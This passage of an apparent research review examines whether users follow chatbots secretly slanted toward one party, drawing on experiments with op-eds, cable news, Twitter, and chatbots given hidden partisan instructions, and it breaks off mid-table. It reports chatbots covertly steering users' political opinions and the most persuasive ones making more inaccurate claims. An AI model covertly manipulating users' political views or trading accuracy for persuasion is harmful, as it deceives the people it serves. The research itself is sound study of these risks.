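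Coppock separates the two effects with an imagined Thanksgiving dinner at which a progressive argues with an uncle who wants a wall on the Mexican border. Compared with a dinner without the uncle, the argument lowers the progressive's support for the wall from 2 to 1 out of 100, because the wall now seems even more like something bigots want. It raises support for other border security from 20 to 25, because some of the uncle's arguments were persuasive. Affection for the uncle falls from 90 to 8. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why an angry reaction to a message is poor evidence that the message failed to persuade.

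Real political messages often contain both arguments and cues. In *Conversation Among Critics*, Eunji Kim says that most persuasive messages now come with group cues. Sides points out that the parties' opinions on many issues have moved apart over the years, and Little replies that this can happen without backfire if the two parties see different information. So it matters for a forecast about chatbots whether the chatbot's answers reveal which party they favor.

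### Zaller's model

The political scientist John Zaller's receive-accept-sample model, from 1992, helps to explain when people follow the other party's arguments. A message can change someone's opinion only if that person takes it in and then doesn't reject it:

chance of change = chance of receiving the message × chance of accepting it once received

The chances of receiving a message and of accepting it both depend on political awareness, or how much a person knows about politics and follows it. More aware people are more likely to receive a message but less likely to accept one from the other side, because they can tell that it conflicts with their own side's position. People who ignore politics would accept many messages but hear very few. In an ordinary campaign, the model therefore predicts the most change among people with moderate awareness, who hear some messages and don't reject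 all of them.

The table applies the formula to a message from the other party. The probabilities are made up for illustration.

| Political awareness | Ordinary campaign, familiar issue | Forced exposure, familiar issue | Forced exposure, obscure issue without party cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 | 1 × 0.8 = 0.80 |
| Middle | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 1 × 0.75 = 0.75 |
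| High | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 | 1 × 0.7 = 0.70 |

With forced exposure, nearly all participants who pay attention receive the message. The least aware people then change their opinions the most, because they no longer miss messages that would persuade them. If the issue is also obscure and the message contains no party cue, even a very aware partisan has little information for judging which side the message supports. For example, a Democrat who follows politics every day may not know which side favors covenant marriage.

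Sampling, the last part of the model, supports the same conclusion. When an interviewer asks for an opinion, people answer from whatever thoughts come to mind, so a new thought has less effect on someone who already has many. If an ad gives someone with 19 thoughts about Donald Trump one more, the new one makes up 5% of the total, while for someone with only one thought about covenant marriage, it would make up half.

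The model allows for some backfire, because a challenge on a familiar subject can remind well-informed people of their counterarguments, which then influence their answers. Iraqi weapons were an extremely familiar and partisan subject in 2005. In contrast, the North Carolina leaflet apparently won votes for a little-known judge in a race without party labels.

### Fox News viewers who watched CNN

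David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, who produced the near-zero estimate for late campaign contact, tested regular viewers of partisan television in a 2025 experiment, *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. These viewers should be among the hardest people to move because they follow politics closely and know which side the other channel is on.

Researchers used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and hardly any CNN, then enrolled 763 people from those households who were willing to watch another channel for pay. The participants were 54 years old on average and watched about 14 hours of Fox a week (Lempinen, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, 2022). Among them, 92% called themselves Republicans (CJR, *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable*, 2022).

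Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of them and offered them $15 an hour to watch CNN in prime time, for up to seven hours a week, from August 31 to September 25, 2020. The others got no offer. To be paid, viewers had to pass quizzes about the programs. On average, they watched 5.8 hours a week and answered 12.4 of 15 quiz questions correctly.

In the first follow-up survey, sent three days after the payments ended, beliefs about current events had changed most. CJR reports that people in the CNN group were 13 points less likely than the control group to agree that Black Lives Matter activists would shoot many more police officers if Biden won, and 11 points less likely to say that the president should focus on violent protesters rather than the coronavirus. They were also more supportive of voting by mail and less likely to think that Democrats were using fraudulent mail-in ballots to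 steal the election.

The CNN group was also less likely to believe that the Trump campaign was taking serious precautions against the virus at its rallies. Broockman and Kalla told Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that the group's overall rating of Trump fell by 3 points on a "feeling thermometer". The group became less likely to believe that Fox would report something bad Trump had done.

But the experiment had no detectable effect on how people voted in November. Their party identification and their attitudes on race, climate change and policing didn't change. They didn't trust Biden or like CNN any more than before.

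Broockman and Kalla told Picot that one expectation beforehand was that these viewers would resist CNN completely. They explain the result by what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each network mostly reports the facts that suit its side. CNN spent much of that month on the pandemic and the election, while Fox concentrated on race and protests. The viewers were hearing things Fox hadn't reported, so in Zaller's terms they had fewer considerations ready to counter what they heard. But viewers who took the offer also watched less Fox, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more CNN from the effect of less Fox.

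### Republicans who followed a liberal Twitter account

The main evidence that people move away from the other party's message comes from a 2017 field experiment. For *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) recruited 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered a random subset $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without telling them what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and nonprofit groups on the opposing political side.

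Participants answered ten policy questions before and after the experiment, and the researchers combined the answers into a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans assigned to the liberal account became more conservative by 0.12, or 2 scale points. Democrats assigned to the conservative account became more liberal by 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Bail and colleagues also report a larger shift, 0.60 (10 scale points), for the 53 Republicans who correctly answered every weekly question about the tweets. They attribute the whole difference between the assigned and control groups to these 53 people, so most of the increase from 0.12 (2 scale points) to 0.60 comes from dividing a similar effect among fewer people. The *t*-statistics, which compare each estimate with its uncertainty, are nearly the same (2.68 and 2.53). The shift of 2 scale points is the better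 number for a forecast.

Bail and colleagues couldn't identify why these Republicans moved away when the Fox viewers had moved closer, but the two designs differ in ways that could matter. The Twitter users saw posts from prominent liberals added to their usual feeds, and such posts make it clear who holds an opinion but have little space for evidence. The Fox viewers watched hours of CNN news reports in place of Fox. The results also conflict less than they seem to, because the two teams asked about different things. Bail and colleagues measured broad policy positions, and Broockman and Kalla found no movement on issues of that kind, such as race and climate change.

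Later social-media experiments have mostly not found the same backfire. One of them is *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side Shows Scarce Boomerang Effects*, whose title states its result. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* contrasts the Twitter result with a two-month Facebook experiment in which news from opposing outlets reduced hostility toward the other party. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a larger test from the 2020 election. Researchers cut what 23,377 users saw from like-minded sources by about a third, which brought them more content from the other side. This had no detectable effect on any of eight measures of attitudes and beliefs.

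### The forecast for a chatbot

| Counter-attitudinal message | Who received it | What researchers measured | Shift toward the message, in scale points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two videos for a higher minimum wage | opponents of an increase | opinion on the policy | 13 |
| Republican senator's op-ed | Democrats on Mechanical Turk | opinion on a flat tax | 9 |
| One report that the death penalty doesn't deter crime | supporters of the death penalty | opinion on the policy | 5.5 |
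| Four weeks of CNN | regular Fox viewers | rating of Trump | 3 |
| A month of conservative tweets | Democrats | broad policy views | −0.3, indistinguishable from zero |
| A month of liberal tweets | Republicans | broad policy views | −2 |

The shifts are largest where researchers asked people about the exact policy in the message, minutes after they saw it. Chatbot experiments usually measure opinions this way, so the upper rows are the better guide.

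Users can therefore be expected to move toward the position of a chatbot slanted against their party. On an unfamiliar policy, they should move at least half as far as users whose party agrees with the chatbot. Half is roughly the ratio for the flat-tax op-ed, and beliefs about deterrence moved about equally in both camps. If a conservative chatbot moved Republicans by 4 scale points on covenant marriage, for example, Democrats should move by 2 to 4. Democrats could move further than Republicans if most Republicans already support the policy and have little room left on the scale.

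The results for 2016 campaign ads suggest that people's views of presidential candidates would move between 0 and 1 scale point toward the other party's message. Even with candidates, a chatbot that brings up facts the user hasn't heard should change beliefs about what a candidate has done more than it changes votes.

Democrats could resist the chatbot's answer on covenant marriage for partisan reasons only if they noticed that it favored the other party, and the chatbot in that experiment had instructions to avoid party labels. So even strong motivated reasoning would not necessarily make Democrats also keep their views on covenant marriage, or move away from it. People would be more likely to move away from the message of a chatbot that cited the other party's politicians, as the Twitter accounts did.

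## Do partisans follow a chatbot that is secretly biased against their party?

Partisans do follow a chatbot biased against their party on subjects they know little about. In the experiment with the covenant-marriage chatbot, Democrats and Republicans moved toward a chatbot slanted against their party about as far as toward one slanted in its favor. This is close to what one would have predicted from the experiments with op-eds and videos, although Fisher and colleagues took it as a challenge to earlier persuasion research. On familiar issues, partisans seem to move less toward a chatbot slanted against their party.

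### Opinions on obscure policies

Fisher and colleagues recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They randomly gave each person a liberal, a conservative or a neutral chatbot, with about 50 people in each combination of party and chatbot. All three chatbots ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, and differed only in their hidden instructions. Participants knew they were talking to an AI model but heard nothing about bias until the end.

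To check that the instructions worked, the researchers gave each version the Political Compass Test, a 62-question quiz that scores economic and social views. The liberal and conservative versions scored on their intended sides. The neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of the questions, compared with 6% for the conservative version and none for the liberal one.

In the first of two tasks, each person learned about one policy that conservatives usually support (covenant marriage, or acting alone in foreign affairs) and one that liberals usually support (apartment zoning, or the law against wildlife trafficking). For each policy, they rated their agreement, sent the chatbot 3 to 20 messages (about five on average), and then rated their agreement again.

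The table gives the change in opinion relative to the neutral chatbot. Positive coefficients indicate movement in a conservative direction. The last column converts each coefficient into an odds ratio toward the chatbot's side, so numbers above 1 mean people followed the chatbot.

| Policy usually supported by | Participants | Chatbot | Coefficient | Odds ratio toward the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
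| conservatives | Democrats | conservative | 0.98 | 2.7 |
| conservatives | Republicans | conservative | 0.19 (not significant) | 1.2 |
| conservatives | Democrats | liberal | −0.85 | 2.3 |
| conservatives | Republicans | liberal | −0.79 | 2.2 |
| liberals | Democrats | conservative | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| liberals | Republicans | conservative | 1.42 | 4.1 |
| liberals | Democrats | liberal | 0.01 (not significant) | 1.0 |
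| liberals | Republicans | liberal | 0.20 (not significant) | 0.8 |

The conservative chatbot moved Democrats and Republicans almost equally on policies that liberals usually support, as did the liberal chatbot on policies that conservatives usually support. The forecast from older experiments was that people would move toward the other party's side at least half as far as that party's supporters do, and they moved well over half as far.

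Covenant marriage and foreign policy are the exception, where the conservative chatbot moved Democrats by 0.98 and Republicans by only 0.19. Fisher and colleagues think Republicans already agreed and had little room left to move. That is plausible, but the difference could also be noise. The standard errors (each coefficient divided by its *t* value) are about 0.36 throughout the table, so the odds ratio of 2.7 for Democrats with the conservative chatbot has a 95% interval of roughly 1.3 to 5.4. Groups of 50 are big enough to show the direction of such a shift but too small to estimate its size precisely.

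The neutral chatbot had already moved both parties toward the liberal policies, so the liberal chatbot's lack of effect on those policies doesn't mean that people resisted it. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans may have liked parts of the policies, such as the wildlife law's criminal penalties, once they learned about them.

Many participants were forming an opinion for the first time. Depending on the policy type, 71% to 75% of Democrats and 53% to 66% of Republicans said they had no prior knowledge of the policy. Fisher and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these people and got similar coefficients, although the liberal chatbot's effect on Republicans was no longer statistically significant in the smaller sample.

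### Advice on a city budget

The second task used more familiar topics. Participants played a mayor who had to divide leftover money among public safety, veterans' services, schools and welfare. They proposed a split, got the chatbot's feedback, discussed it and submitted a final version. The conservative chatbot had hidden instructions to favor more money for safety and veterans, and the liberal chatbot had hidden instructions to favor more for schools and welfare.

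In the budget task, 48% of people asked the chatbot for its opinion, compared with only about 6% in the first task, where people mostly treated it as a search engine.

| Change in share of the budget, in percentage points | Schools | Welfare | Public safety | Veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats with the conservative chatbot | −5.7 | −2.7 | +3.0 | +5.5 |
| Republicans with the liberal chatbot | +5.0 | +3.4 | −6.6 | −1.8 |

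In both cases, people moved about 8.4% of the budget from their own party's usual priorities to the other party's. One Democrat began with 30% for schools and, when the chatbot put safety and veterans first, objected that schools already had too little money. After the chatbot gave more reasons at this person's request, they moved 10 points from schools to veterans.

These figures compare people's final budgets with their own first drafts, so they are not treatment effects. The neutral chatbot gave feedback too, and any adviser might lead people to even out a lopsided budget, as the results for safety suggest. Democrats with the conservative chatbot gave 3 points more to safety, with an interval well above zero, but their change did not differ significantly from that of Democrats with the neutral chatbot (*p* = 0.13). Of the eight changes in the table, four differed significantly from the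 neutral group's: schools and veterans for Democrats, and schools and safety for Republicans.

Fisher and colleagues' results don't show that people shifted more strongly when the chatbot shared their party's slant, although their discussion says they did. In the opinion task, the average coefficient toward the chatbot's side was about 0.6 for like-minded pairs and 0.75 for cross-party pairs, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the budget task, they report that each party's largest changes came with the other side's chatbot. The best support for their claim is that like-minded pairs differed significantly from the neutral group in all eight comparisons, while cross-party pairs did so in four of eight. But the table of those tests lists *p*-values without effect sizes, and a small, consistent shift can have a lower *p*-value than a large, variable one.

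### Did noticing the bias or knowing about AI help?

After both tasks, participants said whether the AI models had seemed biased and how much they knew about AI compared with the general public. Of those who used a biased chatbot, 54% said it was likely or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues conclude that people who recognized the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't, but that knowing more about AI may have reduced the effect slightly.

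The analysis can't support either conclusion. For AI knowledge, the model was

change = β₀ + β₁ × liberal chatbot + β₂ × conservative chatbot + β₃ × AI knowledge

Here β₃ measures whether people who know more about AI moved in a more conservative or more liberal direction than others, whichever chatbot they used. Testing whether knowledge weakens a chatbot's influence requires another term that multiplies knowledge by chatbot type, like the interaction between correction and ideology in Nyhan and Reifler's equation.

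The main evidence that knowing about AI protects people from a biased chatbot is a β₃ of −0.79 among Democrats on the conservative policies. Democrats who knew more about AI ended up further in a liberal direction than other Democrats. That is away from the slant for those who used the conservative chatbot, but toward it for those who used the liberal one. The −0.79 was also the only one of 12 results on AI knowledge to reach the usual threshold for significance. Aldahoul and colleagues did include the interaction between the chatbot and familiarity with language models in their larger experiment, and found no sign that people who were more familiar moved less.

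Comparing people who noticed the bias with people who didn't has the same statistical problem and one more. Participants were asked about bias after the conversations, and those who got the most blatant answers were probably the most likely to notice it. If blatant answers persuade more or less than subtle ones, the comparison mixes the effect of noticing bias with the effect of what people read. Only an experiment that randomly tells some users about the slant can separate the two effects.

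### Does the result contradict earlier research?

In the version published in 2025, Fisher and colleagues call it surprising that people followed a chatbot with the opposite partisanship. They say this challenges research showing that deeply held political beliefs resist change, citing the 1979 death-penalty study and Nyhan and Reifler's work on corrections. They also suggest that chatbots may influence people differently from traditional media.

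The researchers chose the policies because few people would have strong opinions about them, so a Democrat who had never heard of covenant marriage had no existing view to give up. The budget task is a better test of whether partisans abandon their views, since they do disagree about police and welfare, but dividing an imaginary city's spare money isn't the same as giving up a position on either.

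The older studies were also weak evidence that partisans would resist, because most later experiments had found little or no backfire. The chatbot avoided party labels, so partisans had little reason to resist it.

So partisans in this study did not reject everything that came from the other side, and earlier experiments with articles and videos had found the same. The results fit Coppock's idea of parallel persuasion well. To show that chatbots work differently from other media, Fisher and colleagues would have needed a group that read an article making the same case.

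Party was also a poor guide to who disagreed with the chatbot. In one conversation, a Republican with the conservative chatbot asked what multifamily zoning meant and decided to support it because it would help people who can't afford to buy a home. The chatbot raised concerns about traffic, property values and neighborhood character, and the participant went from "agree" to "strongly disagree." In the experiment, this counts as a like-minded pair, even though the chatbot argued against the view the participant had just formed.

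Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, avoided this problem by having the chatbot respond to each person's stated view. They randomly assigned 83 people to a chatbot that always opposed their arguments, one that always supported them, or one that stayed balanced. Each participant prepared with the chatbot, then discussed a social issue with another person by online text chat.

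People who had talked with the opposing chatbot were more likely to change their opinions, even though they trusted it less. This is further evidence that people can dislike a source and still be persuaded by its arguments. It is weak evidence about covert slant, though, because a chatbot that disagrees with everything makes its position obvious. The study also had fewer than 30 people per group and a second conversation before the final measurement, so we can't tell how much of the change the chatbot caused directly.

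### Familiar issues

Aldahoul and colleagues studied gun control, immigration, policing and taxes, issues on which most partisans already have a view. Each of their 1,523 participants considered one proposal per issue. Before deciding on some of the proposals, participants talked with a chatbot for three minutes, and some of the chatbots had hidden instructions to argue for one side.

Those instructions worked in both directions, but in odds terms the effect was about half as large when the chatbot argued against the user's party (ratio 0.48, interval 0.24 to 0.92). This difference was no longer significant after a correction for the number of subgroup tests. An analysis that also included chatbots without instructions to argue gave nearly the same ratio, 0.51, which remained significant after the correction.

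By a rough calculation, an effect "half as large" still moves partisans toward the chatbot. Among all participants, the odds of a conservative answer were about 3.3 times as high after a conservative-steered chat as after a liberal-steered one. About a quarter of the participants were independents, so around 38% of the chats would have crossed party lines. If the effect in those chats was half as large on the log-odds scale, the overall ratio of 3.3 breaks down into about 2.1 for cross-party chats and 4.4 for the rest. The flat-tax op-ed's effect on partisans of the other side was also roughly half as large.

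In a smaller experiment, biased chatbots seem at first to have backfired. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which Americans rated their preferred level of defense spending from 1 to 8 before and after talking with a chatbot that favored an increase, favored a decrease or stayed neutral. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the pro-increase one raised support by 0.43 points, or 6.2% of the scale's range. The pro-decrease one lowered it by about 2.7% of the range, which could be noise.

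Wise and colleagues report that a third of conservatives resisted the pro-decrease chatbot and more than half of liberals resisted the pro-increase one, reinforcing their earlier positions. They call this a backfire effect and say it may be less rare in conversations about values than in factual corrections, but the results from their own neutral group suggest otherwise.

| Share who raised / lowered their preferred spending | Neutral chatbot | Pro-increase chatbot | Pro-decrease chatbot |
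|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | 26% / 17% | 48% / 12% | 34% / 23% |
| Liberals | 13% / 13% | 37% / 11% | 11% / 35% |

Twelve of the 35 conservatives with the pro-decrease chatbot raised their preferred spending, compared with nine of the 35 with the neutral one, so the supposed backfire amounts to three people. Two more conservatives lowered their preferred spending with the pro-decrease chatbot than with the neutral one. Slightly fewer liberals moved away from the pro-increase position with the pro-increase chatbot than with the neutral one. Most of the "resisting" liberals hadn't changed their rating. Wise and colleagues counted some of them as backfire because they defended their position more firmly afterwards, but this report uses "backfire" only for movement away from the message.

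The pro-increase chatbot worked about equally well on conservatives and liberals. Compared with the neutral chatbot, it increased the share of people who raised their preferred spending by 23 percentage points among conservatives and 24 among liberals. The pro-decrease chatbot persuaded liberals but hardly affected conservatives on balance. This resistance fits the older experiments, in which one party sometimes barely moved.

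The experiment probably found more persuasion than a covert slant would produce, for two reasons. The hidden prompts told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user. Wise and colleagues also analyzed only 336 of the 514 people they recruited, leaving out anyone who sent fewer than six messages or didn't finish the survey. If users who disliked the chatbot's argument were more likely to quit, the people who remained were easier to persuade.

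### Slant without instructions

Most people use chatbots that nobody has told to take a side. To measure the slant of such models on the 2024 presidential candidates, Potter and colleagues asked 18 of them about the positive, negative and general effects of Biden's and Trump's policies on 45 topics, ten times each. The models refused 36% of the questions about harm from Biden's policies but 17% of those about harm from Trump's. When they answered, they wrote about 170 words on the benefits of Biden's policies and 147 on the benefits of Trump's. A user would have to ask about both candidates to notice either difference.

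In the experiment with voters, 695 people had five exchanges about the candidates with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The models favored Biden regardless of whom the user supported. Average support for Biden rose from 8.1 to 10.6 points out of 100 among Trump supporters and from 50 to 54.2 among undecided voters. But some Trump supporters became more firmly pro-Trump, and one wrote that what the AI said had made Biden even less appealing.

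These subgroup figures are before-and-after changes, and people who start near the end of a scale can drift toward the middle just because their answers vary from one survey to the next. If that explained the changes, Biden supporters, who started at 93.1, should have drifted down by a similar amount, but they didn't move.

The forecast for presidential candidates was a shift of between 0 and 1 points on the scale toward the other party's message. Trump supporters moved 2.5 points, and the effect in the whole sample, compared with the control group, was 1.5 to 2.3 points. The forecast got the direction right but was too low, even though nobody had instructed these models to persuade.

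The experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot's pro-Biden slant from that of a well-informed conversation about policy, because the control group had no neutral chatbot to talk to. But among undecided voters, those who got more pro-Biden answers moved further toward Biden, which suggests that the slant mattered.

There was no such relationship among Trump supporters. Llama 3, the most pro-Biden of the three models, raised their support for Biden by only 0.8 points, compared with 3.5 for Claude and 3.3 for GPT-4. An obvious slant may put opponents off. But the models differ in many other ways, and we can't tell from only three of them which difference was responsible.

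Aldahoul and colleagues found no effect from models without instructions, but this may not conflict with Potter and colleagues' result. Aldahoul and colleagues' odds ratio between conservative-leaning and liberal-leaning models was 0.98, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.17. If half of people support a proposal, a ratio of 1.17 is the gap between 48% and 52%, so the experiment does not rule out a shift of about 2 percentage points in each direction. Potter and colleagues' estimate is about that size, although it measures points of support rather than changed votes.

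The slant may also have been missing from the conversations. Aldahoul and colleagues chose models based on their answers to survey questions, but only half of the unsteered chats ended on the side the model was supposed to favor, compared with 60% of the steered ones. A model that picks a side when a survey requires it to can still present both sides when a user asks about gun control.

### Framing

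Fisher and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in each budget-task conversation, using a list of 23. All three chatbots relied mostly on appeals to values and authority, repetition, and oversimplified predictions about consequences. The mix of techniques didn't differ significantly between them (*p* = 0.07), and a second list of techniques gave the same result.

The chatbots differed clearly in framing, meaning which aspects of an issue they emphasized. The conservative chatbot talked more about security and defense than the neutral one did, and the liberal chatbot talked more about fairness and equality. News outlets slant their coverage in much the same way. A reader looking for manipulative language would therefore find about as much of it in the neutral chatbot's advice as in the slanted advice.

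This analysis describes the slant but doesn't show that framing changed anyone's budget. A chatbot told to support more money for public safety will naturally talk about safety. People also checked GPT-4's labels for only 5% of the conversations, and they judged only whether the labels seemed reasonable, not whether GPT-4 had missed any. Wise and colleagues set out to isolate framing, but they instructed both slanted chatbots to appeal to fiscal conservatism. The two chatbots differed in the position each one argued for.

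The history summaries are a better test, because their facts were accurate and the bias was in the emphasis and tone. Shu and colleagues had 1,912 people read about the Seattle strike and the student protests, then asked their opinions on related questions, such as whether strikes are appropriate. The liberal framing moved conservatives about as far as it moved liberals. Compared with Wikipedia's version, it shifted opinions in a liberal direction by 4.8 scale points among conservatives, 4.4 among moderates and 5.1 among liberals.

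The conservative framing moved conservative readers by 4.3 points but had no detectable effect on moderates or liberals. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instruction may have clashed with GPT-4o's liberal lean and produced a weaker text. Liberals might also have recognized and rejected the framing. But Democrats in Fisher and colleagues' experiment readily followed a conservative chatbot, so they don't seem to resist conservative messages in general.

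The smaller effect of the default summaries wasn't statistically significant within any of the three ideological groups, so we can't tell from this experiment whether conservatives follow a latent liberal slant as readily as a deliberate one.

Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, had thought there was a good chance that such short texts would have no effect. Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, reports that the team picked the strike and the protests because few people today know about them. Karell expects that summaries of the September 11 attacks or the January 6 riot at the US Capitol would probably have changed nothing, since many readers already have firm opinions about those events.

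## Does conversation persuade more than the same case in a static message?

The chatbots that Hackenburg and colleagues instructed to persuade moved British adults by 9.4 scale points on average, while a 2016 campaign ad moved Americans by 1.2. Conversation does seem to help, at least in the short run. But a short text by the same model moved people by 6 to 7 points without conversation, so most of the difference between chatbots and ads must have other causes. The biggest is probably the subject, since the ads were about presidential candidates and the chatbots argued about single policies.

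### A chatbot against a 200-word text

In two of their three studies, Hackenburg and colleagues had some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with a chatbot. The same model wrote the message and held the conversations, GPT-4o in one study and GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, in the other.

Static messages from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and conversations with it moved them 2.94 points more. For GPT-4.5, static messages moved opinions by 6.9 points, and conversations added 3.60. The researchers describe these gains as 41% and 52%. The second figure matches their numbers, but 2.94 is 48% of 6.1, so conversations were roughly one and a half times as persuasive as static messages in both studies. The gains are very unlikely to be due to chance, since their 95% intervals run from about 1.5 to 4.4 points for GPT-4o and from 2.6 to 4.7 for GPT-4.5. But the advantage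 may not last, since GPT-4o's conversations and static messages had nearly equal effects among people who answered again a month later.

The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and most people can read 200 words in about one. The comparison therefore measures what a whole chatbot session adds to a short text, including more time and material, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from the chatbot responding to the user.

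### Facts, personal details and accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues think conversations persuade mainly through information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a chatbot makes in a conversation. They randomly gave each chatbot one of eight prompts. One was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. Others were to tell stories, appeal to the user's moral values, or show that similar people agreed, and the most basic was only to be as persuasive as possible.

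The facts prompt had the largest effect, 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Prompts that led to more claims tended to persuade more, by about 0.3 points for each extra claim. Across all the conditions tested, information density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion.

Each chatbot got a randomly chosen prompt, so the differences in results between prompts were caused by the prompts. The effect of the claims themselves is less certain, because asking for facts probably also changes the tone and length of the answers.

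Claims may not account for the whole advantage of conversation over text either. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, which at 0.3 points each would add about 1.7 points. That is only about half of the gain from conversation, even if the static text had contained no claims. This rough calculation would understate the role of information if the first few claims persuade more than later ones.

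Personalization increased the chatbots' persuasiveness much less than offering facts did. Some chatbots received the participant's starting opinion and reasons for it, and in later studies the researchers also trained them with details such as age, gender and party. This personalization added 0.43 points on average to an effect of 8.5. It should have added more if people differed greatly in which arguments persuaded them, so the result fits Coppock's view that different groups respond to the same information in similar ways.

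The most persuasive chatbots were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of all the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of two professionals. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate with the facts prompt, compared with 78% with the other prompts. In the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, the average effect was 15.9 points, and the chatbot made 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate.

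False claims don't seem to be what persuades people, though. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use made-up information, it made inaccurate claims slightly more often than with the ordinary facts prompt but wasn't more persuasive. The errors look more like a side effect of making so many claims.

### An experiment that found no clear gain

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that a conversation persuaded people no more than a single message. They ran two experiments in May 2024, each with more than 1,800 Americans. One was about immigration, and the other was about whether teachers should bring their political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's own position, except for people who started out neutral, in one of four ways:

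- a single message written for a general audience
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which the chatbot argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview," in which the chatbot asked questions to help people find their own reasons for changing their minds

People in the treatment groups generally moved 2.5 to 4 scale points further toward GPT-4's position than the control groups, who read or chatted about board games. The two single messages and the argumentative conversation worked about equally well. The motivational interview, which the researchers had expected to work best, was often the weakest, and on immigration it had no detectable effect.

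Conversation may have had one advantage. On the schools question, people who chatted became somewhat more willing to see their opponents as reasonable, while people who read a message didn't. Argyle and colleagues suspect this happened because the chatbot often argued for tolerance on that topic.

Hackenburg and colleagues' study was far larger, but the studies also differed in what the conversations contained. Argyle and colleagues tried to keep the arguments the same to isolate the effect of interacting with a message. They had GPT-4o summarize each text's main argument in a sentence, and the summaries overlapped heavily across the four groups. They had also told the argumentative chatbot to imitate how ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. Hackenburg's chatbots, by contrast, could bring up new facts with every reply. If new facts are the main reason conversation works, Argyle's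 conversations offered little that the single message didn't. This is uncertain, because similar summaries don't prove that the texts contained similar numbers of claims.

The treatments in Argyle's experiments were also shorter, lasting a few minutes at most.

The results may conflict less than they seem to. In Hackenburg's studies, conversation had about a 50% larger effect than a text. A 50% increase in Argyle's smaller effects would be only about 1 to 2 points. Argyle and colleagues say they could reliably detect differences larger than about 1.5 points, so they could have missed a gain of that size.

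It is harder to explain why all of Argyle's effects were so small. Just over 70% of the participants in each experiment initially disagreed with GPT-4's position, and Hackenburg's chatbots moved such people by 15.2 points on average. The questions are probably part of the reason. Argyle and colleagues asked about several broad aspects of a heavily debated subject, such as border spending and the number of immigrants, while Hackenburg and colleagues asked how far people agreed with the specific position the chatbot had argued for.

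### Elaboration and tailored rebuttal

Argyle and colleagues designed their experiments to test a theory about elaboration, which means weighing a message's arguments, asking questions and coming up with objections. According to the elaboration likelihood model, which Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s, people who think hard about a message respond to the quality of its arguments, and any change in their opinions tends to last. People who don't think hard rely on simpler cues, such as who is speaking.

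A conversation might make people think harder about the arguments than a static message would, because they have to write replies. But people who think harder about an unwelcome message can also find more reasons to reject it. The elaboration likelihood model therefore doesn't clearly predict that conversation will persuade more than a static message, unless the arguments are good and the listener is fairly open to them.

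Evidence from chatbots suggests that hearing new arguments persuades people more than coming up with arguments themselves. The motivational interview relied on people's own reasons and did poorly. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports a similar result from political debates with an AI partner. Arguing for the opposing side changed people's views less than the researchers expected. People who defended their own side softened their position after hearing the AI's arguments against it. Their views on three issues outside the debate didn't change, so the debate doesn't seem to have made them more moderate in general.

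Conversation may also persuade more because a chatbot can respond to each user's own objections. Someone who hears an argument for a higher minimum wage may worry that it would put a local café out of business. A static message can answer that objection only if its writer anticipated it, whereas a chatbot can answer it when the user raises it. This is plausible because older research on one-sided messages found that messages that raised and refuted objections persuaded better than messages that ignored them.

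The small gain that Hackenburg and colleagues found from personalization doesn't rule out a larger gain from rebuttal. A chatbot may know a person's age and party but not what bothers them about a policy, and to answer an objection it doesn't need to know anything else about the person.

The direct evidence on rebuttal is weak. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and Quan Le used a model to rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies. Opinions moved more when the chatbot responded directly to the user's earlier points, and less when it challenged or rebutted the user. But a chatbot has more to rebut when the user is already unconvinced, so opinions could move less in those conversations even if rebuttals work.

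A better test would compare people who talk with the chatbot to people who read the transcript of a stranger's conversation with it. The readers would see the same claims at the same length, but the rebuttals would address someone else's objections. The difference in persuasion between the groups would come much closer to measuring the effect of having one's own objections answered.

### How much of the gap with ads comes from conversation?

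Hackenburg's static texts make it possible to divide the gap between chatbots and ads into two parts:

conversation − ad = (conversation − static text) + (static text − ad)

Only the first part can come from interaction, because nobody interacted with the static text. The ad in the table is the average 2016 presidential ad.

| Effect in scale points | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 9.0 | 10.5 |
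| Static text | 6.1 | 6.9 |
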